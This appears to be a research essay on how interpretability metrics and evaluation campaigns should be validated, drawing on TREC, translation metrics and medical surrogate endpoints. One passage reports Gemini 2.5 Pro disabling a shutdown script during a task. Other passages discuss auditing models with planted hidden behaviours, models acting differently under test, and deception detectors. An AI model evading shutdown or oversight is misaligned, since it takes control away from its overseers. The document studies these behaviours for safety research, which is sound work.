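Mueller, Geiger and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) for language models in 2025. One track tests methods for finding circuits, and the other tests methods for finding where a model stores a particular variable, such as a digit it has to carry in a sum. On the second track, a method trained with labels did best, while SAE features did no better than the model's neurons. This agrees with the other comparisons in which SAEs failed to beat simpler methods.

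BlackboxNLP, an academic workshop on the inner workings of language models, turned MIB into a shared task in 2025. Its findings paper, by Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, reports that three teams submitted eight methods to the circuit track and one team submitted two methods to the other track. The best entries in both tracks improved on existing results. Some of the gains on circuits came from combining several methods. The organisers left the leaderboard open afterwards.

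Three teams is far fewer than the 25 groups at the first TREC, though TREC's interactive track also began with three. The low number matters less for MIB than for a search campaign, because MIB mostly scores a circuit by running experiments on the model, so its scores don't depend on what other teams found. But results from so few teams can't show much about which approaches work best in general, and if one team stays away, a whole type of method can go untested.

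In MIB, as in TREC's ordinary tracks, nobody has to use the results for anything. A method can rank higher by locating a variable more precisely, whether or not this helps someone predict or correct the model's behaviour. The SaTML competition came closer to the goal of interpretability but, like TREC's interactive track, required new human participants to test each tool.

AI agents like the auditor in *AuditBench* could make such a campaign easier to repeat. An organiser could keep the same agent and models, then test a new tool a year later under almost the same conditions. The organiser would need to choose an agent whose developer won't withdraw it, and keep some models secret so that later agents could not learn the answers in training. People would still need to take part occasionally, to check whether the tools that help the agent also help them.

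### Who could run a lasting campaign?

An academic workshop is the easiest place to start a shared evaluation campaign, because it already attracts researchers and has volunteers to organise a task. But it can rarely afford years of human studies or large models. TREC cost between $1.5 million and $2.2 million a year from 1998 to 2009, in 2009 dollars, by the lower of the two totals in Rowe and colleagues' study.

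A government institute could offer more money and greater neutrality. NIST has the longest experience, but its help with judging is no longer certain. Its call for 2027 requires every proposal to include an assessment plan "that does not rely on NIST resources", because NIST can't predict what it will have available. The UK AI Security Institute is another candidate because it already tests leading companies' models before release, but it would have to commit to scoring other groups' methods every year, which is a different job from testing new models.

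AI companies have the most relevant models and plenty of money, but they would be poor judges of a contest that included their own tools. They could supply models and computing power to an independent organiser instead. TREC has always divided the work similarly. DARPA paid for its first collection, universities and companies built many of the later ones, and volunteers lead the tracks.

Anthropic and OpenAI have given outside evaluators much closer access to their work. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, would have access similar to its employees'. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which covers METR, Apollo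 Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each evaluator has an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

An embedded evaluator investigates one company's systems and practices and may find problems that no outsider could see, while a campaign compares many groups' methods on the same material under the same rules. Other researchers can't repeat an embedded team's work without the same access, and the work usually leaves no test set for them to use. Embedded teams at two companies could reach different conclusions because their models or tools differ, or because one team had more time.

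Shared campaigns and embedded evaluators could still help each other. Campaigns lack examples of unwanted behaviour that arose in ordinary training, and embedded evaluators are well placed to find them. If a team established the cause of such a behaviour, and the company agreed to share the model with a neutral organiser, other groups could test whether their tools would have found it too.

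## Against which outcome, and with how much evidence, should an interpretability metric be validated?

Some researchers want an interpretability metric to predict success at tasks that matter for safety, while others want it to measure how well people understand a model, even if they can't use that understanding yet. Whichever outcome they choose, a validation study needs enough methods and precise enough measurements to detect agreement between the metric and the outcome. Many studies so far have lacked one or both.

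### Tasks or understanding

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team argued that researchers should measure progress by how well their methods do on concrete tasks. A project starts with a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, such as stopping models from behaving differently during tests. The goal usually concerns future models, so researchers choose a "proxy task" they can attempt today, such as making a current model stop recognising tests. The team considers a proxy task good if success would make you believe you had come closer to the goal. Performance on such a task is still a proxy for downstream usefulness, but a much closer one than a score like reconstruction error.

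The team formed this view partly from its work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In 2024 it designed SAEs with lower reconstruction error, but it could not say how low the error had to be or what lowering it would make possible. It learned more by testing whether classifiers built on SAE features performed better on unfamiliar data. They generally did not. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025) that an objective task shows whether an insight is true, and the task's link to a safety goal shows whether the insight is useful.

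A few days later, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended full understanding as a goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares testing a model from the outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each test reveals little, and a programmer who switches to a proper debugger often finds that several of their assumptions were wrong. He also expects future AI to differ a lot from current models, and someone who knows why a safety method works is more likely to notice when it is about to stop working.

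Gao disagrees that this aim leaves researchers without feedback. One of his preferred tests replaces a feature's real activity with the activity that a written explanation predicts, then checks whether the model still works as well. Another, causal scrubbing, swaps activity between inputs wherever the explanation implies that this should make no difference. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers use weaker tests and tighten them as methods improve. His team can now explain some simple behaviours with about six small components, whereas the circuit for indirect object identification has 26 whole attention heads. But part of this improvement comes from the models, because the team trained new ones that are easier to interpret.

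A reader of Gao's essay objected that nobody could hold a whole model in their head. Even answering one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. If researchers settle for good partial answers, their aim is hard to distinguish from the DeepMind team's.

The opposite worry is that researchers will pursue task scores instead of understanding. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 blog post by Yogesh, describes two scoreboards, one for what researchers learn about a model and one for how much a method improves a chosen result. Interpretability methods require the extra work of looking inside the model, yet on the second scoreboard they compete with simpler methods such as prompting. Yogesh expects researchers to continue only the work that wins on the second scoreboard, regardless of what the rest revealed. One of his examples is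 the natural-language autoencoder, which could become a popular auditing tool even though its developers warn that it may describe things absent from the model's activity.

Yogesh gives no evidence that this has happened, but it could. The DeepMind team reduced its work on SAEs after simpler methods outperformed them, though it still recommends SAEs for discovering things nobody was looking for. One critic of the team's post added that people who make important discoveries can rarely say in advance what the discoveries will be good for. The team accepts that this may be true and wants part of the field to follow its curiosity, but thinks too many researchers already do.

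The team's best reply is that a task can test understanding directly, because anyone who understands why a model does something should be able to predict what would change that behaviour. In the team's example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. They predicted that it would comply if the prompt said that shutdown came first. With that change, it always did. This test doesn't depend on whether the explanation beats a rival method on a safety task, and it required no access to the model's internals.

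Sharkey and colleagues define understanding as the ability to use knowledge of a model's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve another practical goal. This definition suits both camps, and it means that a metric of understanding needs validating as much as any other metric. Researchers can do this by testing predictions on new inputs. The remaining disagreement is mostly about how long to wait for practical results. Gao hopes for knowledge that will apply to models nobody has built yet, and no task on current models can show whether he is right.

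Prediction has its own problems as a standard. Readers can often predict a model's behaviour without an explanation, so researchers have to measure how much the explanation improves readers' predictions. A metric validated with one kind of reader may also fail with another. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain themselves. The explanations helped weak language models predict what the trained model would do after a change to its prompt, but misled strong ones because many of the explanations were specific, confident and wrong.

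### The same argument in search

Search researchers have long defended a test that leaves out the user. Voorhees (2008), in *On Test Collections for Adaptive Information Retrieval*, follows Karen Spärck Jones in calling document ranking the "core competency" of a search system. Good ranking is necessary for a system to help people, but not sufficient. Even this simplified test needs many topics, because differences between users and topics affect results more than differences between systems do. Voorhees argues that adding a little more detail about users would make experiments far less sensitive or far more expensive.

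She went further in *The Evolution of Cranfield* (2019), crediting the method's success largely to its limitations. Ranking is enough like real searching to be informative, yet simple enough for anyone to test with few resources. Gao could make a similar case for testing how faithful a circuit is. Perhaps every useful application of interpretability will need faithful circuits, even though they are not enough on their own.

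But in her slides on the philosophy of evaluation, Voorhees also cites numerous techniques that researchers developed in the laboratory and that later improved search engines in ordinary use. Interpretability has few cases in which a method chosen for its proxy score then did better than the alternatives at a real task. Until it has more, the claim that a score measures a core competency is a hypothesis to test.

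Boxo argues that researchers who build tools without understanding the model must do more work later to validate them. His example is a probe that detects deception. Researchers can train one without knowing how the model deceives, but then they have no theory that predicts when the probe will fail, so they must test it in many situations to find out. The amount of evidence therefore matters more when researchers favor practical tasks.

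### How many methods a study needs

A study that compares two rankings has only as many data points as it has methods. With few methods, rankings often agree by luck. If there is no real relationship and there are no ties, Kendall's tau averages zero, with a standard deviation of

√( 2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)) )

where n is the number of methods. The last column of the table shows how high tau must be for the usual two-sided test to call it significant at the 5% level.

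| Methods | Standard deviation of tau by chance | Smallest significant tau |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.41 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.51 |
| 30 | 0.13 | 0.26 |

Five methods can be ranked in 120 ways. One order matches a given ranking perfectly, four differ from it on one pair, and nine differ on two pairs. These 14 orders have a tau of at least 0.6, and another 14 have a tau of −0.6 or lower. Two unrelated rankings would therefore agree or disagree this strongly in 28 of 120 cases, a probability of 0.23. The probability of a tau of at least 0.8 in either direction is still 0.08. With four methods, perfect agreement or perfect reversal also has a probability of 0.08, so a study of four methods cannot produce a significant result.

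A researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting a relationship needs about a dozen methods if the true tau is 0.6 and about 40 if it is 0.3, assuming scores roughly follow a bell curve. These numbers also assume that the methods are reasonably independent. The 90 SAEs in Wang and colleagues' steering study share three language models and five designs, so they provide less information than 90 unrelated SAEs would.

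A small study that finds no significant agreement is therefore weak evidence against a metric. If ten methods give a tau of 0.2, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.7. At the low end, the metric picks the worse of two methods more often than the better one, and at the high end it picks the better one 85% of the time. Researchers should report the range, because "no significant correlation" sounds as if they had shown that the metric doesn't work.

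### How noise hides agreement

Noise in either measurement makes agreement look weaker than it is. Reliability, as a number, is the share of the variation in a score that comes from lasting differences between methods. If the errors in the two scores are unrelated, then on average

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of proxy × reliability of outcome)

If the true correlation is 0.8 and the reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.7, the study will typically find a correlation of 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.7) = 0.47. A reader might conclude that the metric explains less than a quarter of the variation in usefulness, when it explains almost two thirds.

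If the researchers average four independent runs of each score, the reliabilities rise to 0.80 and 0.90, and the expected correlation rises to 0.68. They can also estimate the true correlation by dividing the observed one by the square root of the product of the reliabilities, but this magnifies sampling error, and in a small study the corrected value can exceed 1. The formula is for ordinary correlations, and noise lowers tau by a different amount.

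Errors that the two scores share, by contrast, inflate the measured agreement between them. If one language model grades both the explanations and the final task, its biases can raise both scores for the same methods. More runs with the same grader won't fix this.

Reliability also depends on which methods a study includes, because the same amount of noise obscures small differences between methods more than large ones. In Chanin's audit, for example, most SAE metrics could not distinguish small variations on one design. A validation study cannot find agreement between an outcome and a score that is mostly noise.

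### One bad method

Mathur and colleagues showed that a few very bad translation systems can make a metric look better than it is. In one extreme case, the metric YiSi-2 had a correlation of 0.92 with human ratings across 22 English–German systems, but −0.01 without the two systems that were much worse than the rest.

An outlier can also lower a metric's correlation with human ratings. For English–Russian, YiSi-2 gave one poor system a very high score. The correlation was −0.77 with that system and 0.13 without it. Mathur and colleagues recommend reporting the correlation both with and without outliers, because a large scoring error is evidence of a real fault in the metric. They identify outliers by their human ratings alone, so that researchers can't remove a system just because the metric scored it wrongly.

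Tau is less sensitive to extreme values, but it doesn't remove the problem. If the two rankings of five methods agree on five pairs and disagree on five, tau is 0. Adding a method that comes last in both rankings creates five more pairs, and the rankings agree on all of them. Tau rises to 5/15 = 0.33, although the metric is no better at comparing the original five methods.

Looking only at the best methods gives unstable results when the group is small. When Mathur and colleagues took the German–English systems that people ranked second to fifth, BLEU correlated perfectly with the human ratings. For the top four systems, three of which were also in the first group, the correlation was −1.

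Narrowing the range also lowers a correlation, even if the metric's errors stay the same size. Suppose a metric has a correlation of 0.8 with usefulness across all methods. Among a group of methods whose scores vary only a third as much, the correlation would be about 0.41, and the metric would be much less helpful to a researcher choosing within that group.

### Agreement between families and within them

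A metric can also agree with the outcome across families of methods without predicting which methods within a family do better. Suppose two families have four methods each, and every method in the newer family beats every method in the older one on both the proxy and the outcome. The two rankings then agree on all 16 pairs that span the families. Suppose also that within each family they agree on three pairs and disagree on three. Tau is 16/28 = 0.57 overall, which many researchers would consider encouraging, but zero within each family.

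Such a metric could help someone choose between families. But people who develop a method mostly compare versions of it, and the metric would do no better than chance at that. Summarisation researchers have found this kind of weakness in ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with one written by a person. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) cites evidence that ROUGE-1's correlation with human judgments is close to zero for systems with similar scores. According to *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (2022), the gains researchers commonly report may be too small to predict how people would judge the systems.

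Mathur and colleagues therefore also examined decisions about pairs of systems. A researcher who trusts a metric can accept a change that people would not consider an improvement, or reject one that they would. Requiring a larger gain in the metric reduces the first error but increases the second. For the best translation metrics, the gain needed to avoid most false improvements was so large that few real improvements would have met it. This analysis is more useful than a correlation because researchers can use it to judge how much to trust a gain of a particular size.

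### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have a similar problem with surrogate endpoints, measurements such as blood pressure or tumour size that they use in place of outcomes such as survival. They have learned from serious mistakes that a surrogate's correlation with the outcome is not enough to validate it.

Doctors in the 1980s knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die. Many prescribed drugs that suppressed these heartbeats, believing that the drugs saved lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this belief in patients whose extra heartbeats had already been reduced by a drug. Over about ten months, 63 of the 755 patients who took encainide or flecainide died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. The drugs had improved the surrogate, the frequency of extra heartbeats, but they also affected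 the heart in other ways.

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice set out conditions for a valid surrogate. The treatment must affect both the surrogate and the true outcome, and the surrogate must be related to the outcome. His last condition, the hardest to meet, is that the surrogate must capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. Once researchers know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment the patient received must not help them predict the outcome any better.

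Interpretability researchers could apply this condition to SAEs. If two designs have the same interpretability score but auditors consistently do better with one of them, the score doesn't capture everything that affects auditors' performance. Like the observation that patients with more extra heartbeats die more often, a comparison of finished SAEs shows only a correlation. It doesn't show that raising a particular SAE's score will make that SAE more useful, because a third factor, such as the language model, could affect both the score and the usefulness.

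Prentice's last condition is so strict that researchers can rarely show that a surrogate meets it. Statisticians later developed a more practical approach that combines many trials. They ask whether treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the true outcome more, with each trial as one data point. They can then estimate how large an effect on the surrogate must be before they can expect any benefit to patients. Mathur and colleagues used much the same calculation to get their threshold for translation metrics.

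Drug regulators sometimes accept a surrogate before it has been fully validated. The US Food and Drug Administration can grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The company normally has to confirm the benefit in later trials, and the agency can withdraw the approval if those trials fail. Regulators also accept a surrogate only for a particular disease and type of drug, because a surrogate that works for one type may mislead for another. A similar rule would suit interpretability. Researchers could use a plausible metric while they explore, provided they validate it on a real task before a safety decision depends on it, and again for each new family of methods.

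### A validation from start to finish

Suppose a group wants to know whether the automated interpretability score can help auditors choose an SAE. Its safety goal is to find hidden behaviour in a model before release. As a proxy task, the group has an AI agent audit 50 models, 40 with a planted behaviour and ten without. The group plants the behaviours with several training methods so that the results don't depend on the traces that one method leaves.

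The task is still vague, and Hullman, in *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability*, suggests using decision theory to make it precise. Researchers should state which facts are uncertain, which actions the auditor can take, what information it sees and how they will score each answer. Here the uncertain fact is which behaviour a model has, if any. The auditor is an agent that can chat with the model and see its active SAE features with their descriptions. It then gives one answer, which earns a point if it is right. Always answering "none" scores 20%, so a sensible auditor should score at least that.

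The group must tell the agent these rules. Hullman points out that researchers often give participants one scoring rule, or none, and analyse the results with another. An auditor who isn't penalised for wrong accusations will reasonably guess more freely than one who is, so a tool could look bad only because its users were aiming for a different score from the one used in the analysis.

She also recommends estimating the best score achievable with the available information. If it is barely above 20%, the task can't distinguish good tools from bad ones. An explanation comes from the model, so it can't add information for an ideal auditor who already has full access to the model and unlimited time. Real auditors have neither, so one tool can help them more than another. The group can't calculate the best achievable score for an open-ended audit, but it can roughly estimate it by giving its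 strongest agent every tool and plenty of time.

Next, the group chooses 30 SAEs, ten from each of three designs, all trained on the same language model. The group also tests the agent with chat alone and with a simple prompting tool. Sharkey and colleagues regard a fair comparison with such baselines on real tasks as the highest standard for an interpretability tool. In another condition, the agent sees real features with shuffled descriptions. If the agent does as well with these as with the correct descriptions, the correct descriptions did not help it.

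The group should run a small pilot before running the full study. The metric can only predict differences in usefulness if the SAEs differ in usefulness, and SAEs gave auditors little benefit in *AuditBench*. If all 30 SAEs turn out to be about equally useful, the group can stop and conclude that the choice of SAE hardly matters for this task, even if their scores differ.

Suppose instead that the agent succeeds about 40% of the time and that the SAEs' true success rates have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The table shows roughly what the group would find if the true correlation between the score and success were 0.8 and the score had a reliability of 0.9.

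| Audits of each model with each SAE | Total audits with SAEs | Reliability of success rates | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 0.34 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 9,000 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| 20 | 30,000 | 0.91 | 0.72 |

Six audits of each model look like a good compromise. The total of 9,000 is large but realistic, since *AuditBench* ran more than 11,000. More audits of the same models wouldn't show whether the result holds for other behaviours, so beyond this point the group should spend its money on more models.

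It then writes down its analysis plan before seeing any results, because researchers can defend many different choices. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of metrics for generated text, shows how much validation studies differ in their tasks, data, correlation measures and significance tests. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), one translation metric ranks first, fifth, sixth, seventh or eighth on the same data, depending on how the researchers measure its agreement with people. Testing many metrics also makes false positives more likely. A group that tested eight worthless and unrelated metrics would have a 34% chance of finding at least one significant result.

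Our group chooses as its main result the tau within each design, averaged over the three designs. If the score were worthless, this average would have a standard deviation of 0.14. The group will recommend the score for choosing between similar SAEs if the average is at least 0.4, at which point choosing by score would give the better SAE about 70% of the time. It also decides in advance to report the overall tau, the result without outliers, and a comparison with a trivial predictor such as the number of active features, since a metric that predicts no better than that number isn't worth calculating.

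During the audits, the group uses the same models, agent and time limit for every SAE and compares the results model by model. As in side-by-side search tests, this removes much of the noise, because some behaviours are easy to find with any tool. It can also greatly reduce the sample size needed. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) gives a variance of 0.655 for the quality of summaries on a five-point scale. Even with perfect raters, researchers would need about 1,000 summaries from each of two systems to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 between them. About 500 articles would be enough if both systems summarised the same ones and their quality had a correlation of 0.5 across articles.

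The group also reports each SAE's uplift over chat alone. This doesn't change the ranking of the SAEs, since the same chat-only success rate is subtracted from each one's success rate, but it shows whether even the best SAE is worth using. An interpretability score could rank 30 SAEs perfectly even if auditors did worse with every one of them than with chat alone.

As in a drug trial, the group also needs to change the proxy and measure the effect on the outcome. It adjusts the training of several of the SAEs in ways that developers commonly try, and keeps the version of each with the higher interpretability score. It then repeats the audits with the old and new versions. If the new versions don't help the agent more, the earlier correlation probably came from something else that the better SAEs had in common.

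If the score passes, the group can use it to reduce the number of audits in later studies, but not to replace them. Prediction-powered evaluation, for example, uses a metric's scores on many cases and corrects them with real outcomes on a few. How many fewer real outcomes are needed depends on how well the metric predicts individual cases. A correlation of 0.4 reduces the number by at most 0.4², or 16%. Even a metric that is good at showing which system is better on average may reduce the number of audits very little.

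### Testing again after people optimise the metric

A successful validation applies to the methods that existed at the time. BLEU has hardly changed since 2002, but Mathur and colleagues describe how its correlation with human ratings for English and German changed every year from 2006 to 2016. In the early years, some of the strongest systems used hand-written grammar rules and tended to get low BLEU scores. By 2016 few teams entered rule-based systems, which mostly did worse than the others. Later, most metrics agreed well with human ratings of neural systems.

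When developers choose the design with the highest score, its score is usually further above average than its usefulness. Suppose a metric has a correlation of 0.6 with usefulness and a team picks the best of 100 designs. The winner's score will typically be about 2.5 standard deviations above average, but its usefulness only about 1.5, because part of its lead comes from luck or from some quality that raises the score but that users don't need. This happens even if nobody tries to exploit the metric.

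Deliberately optimising a metric can do more harm. Google DeepMind's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. The detector could score perfectly on a benchmark of such admissions and still miss a model that deceives without stating its plan. The team advises researchers to check regularly for ways that progress on their task could fail to advance the goal, and to replace the task when that happens.

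Our group should therefore repeat the audits after other teams have spent about a year trying to raise the score. The new audits should include those teams' newest SAEs, some of the original SAEs for comparison, and behaviours that nobody has used before. If the score still ranks the old SAEs correctly but fails on the new ones, developers have probably learned to raise it without making their tools more useful. If it fails on both, the new behaviours or a more capable auditing agent may have changed which tools help, and our group would have to validate the score again for the new task.
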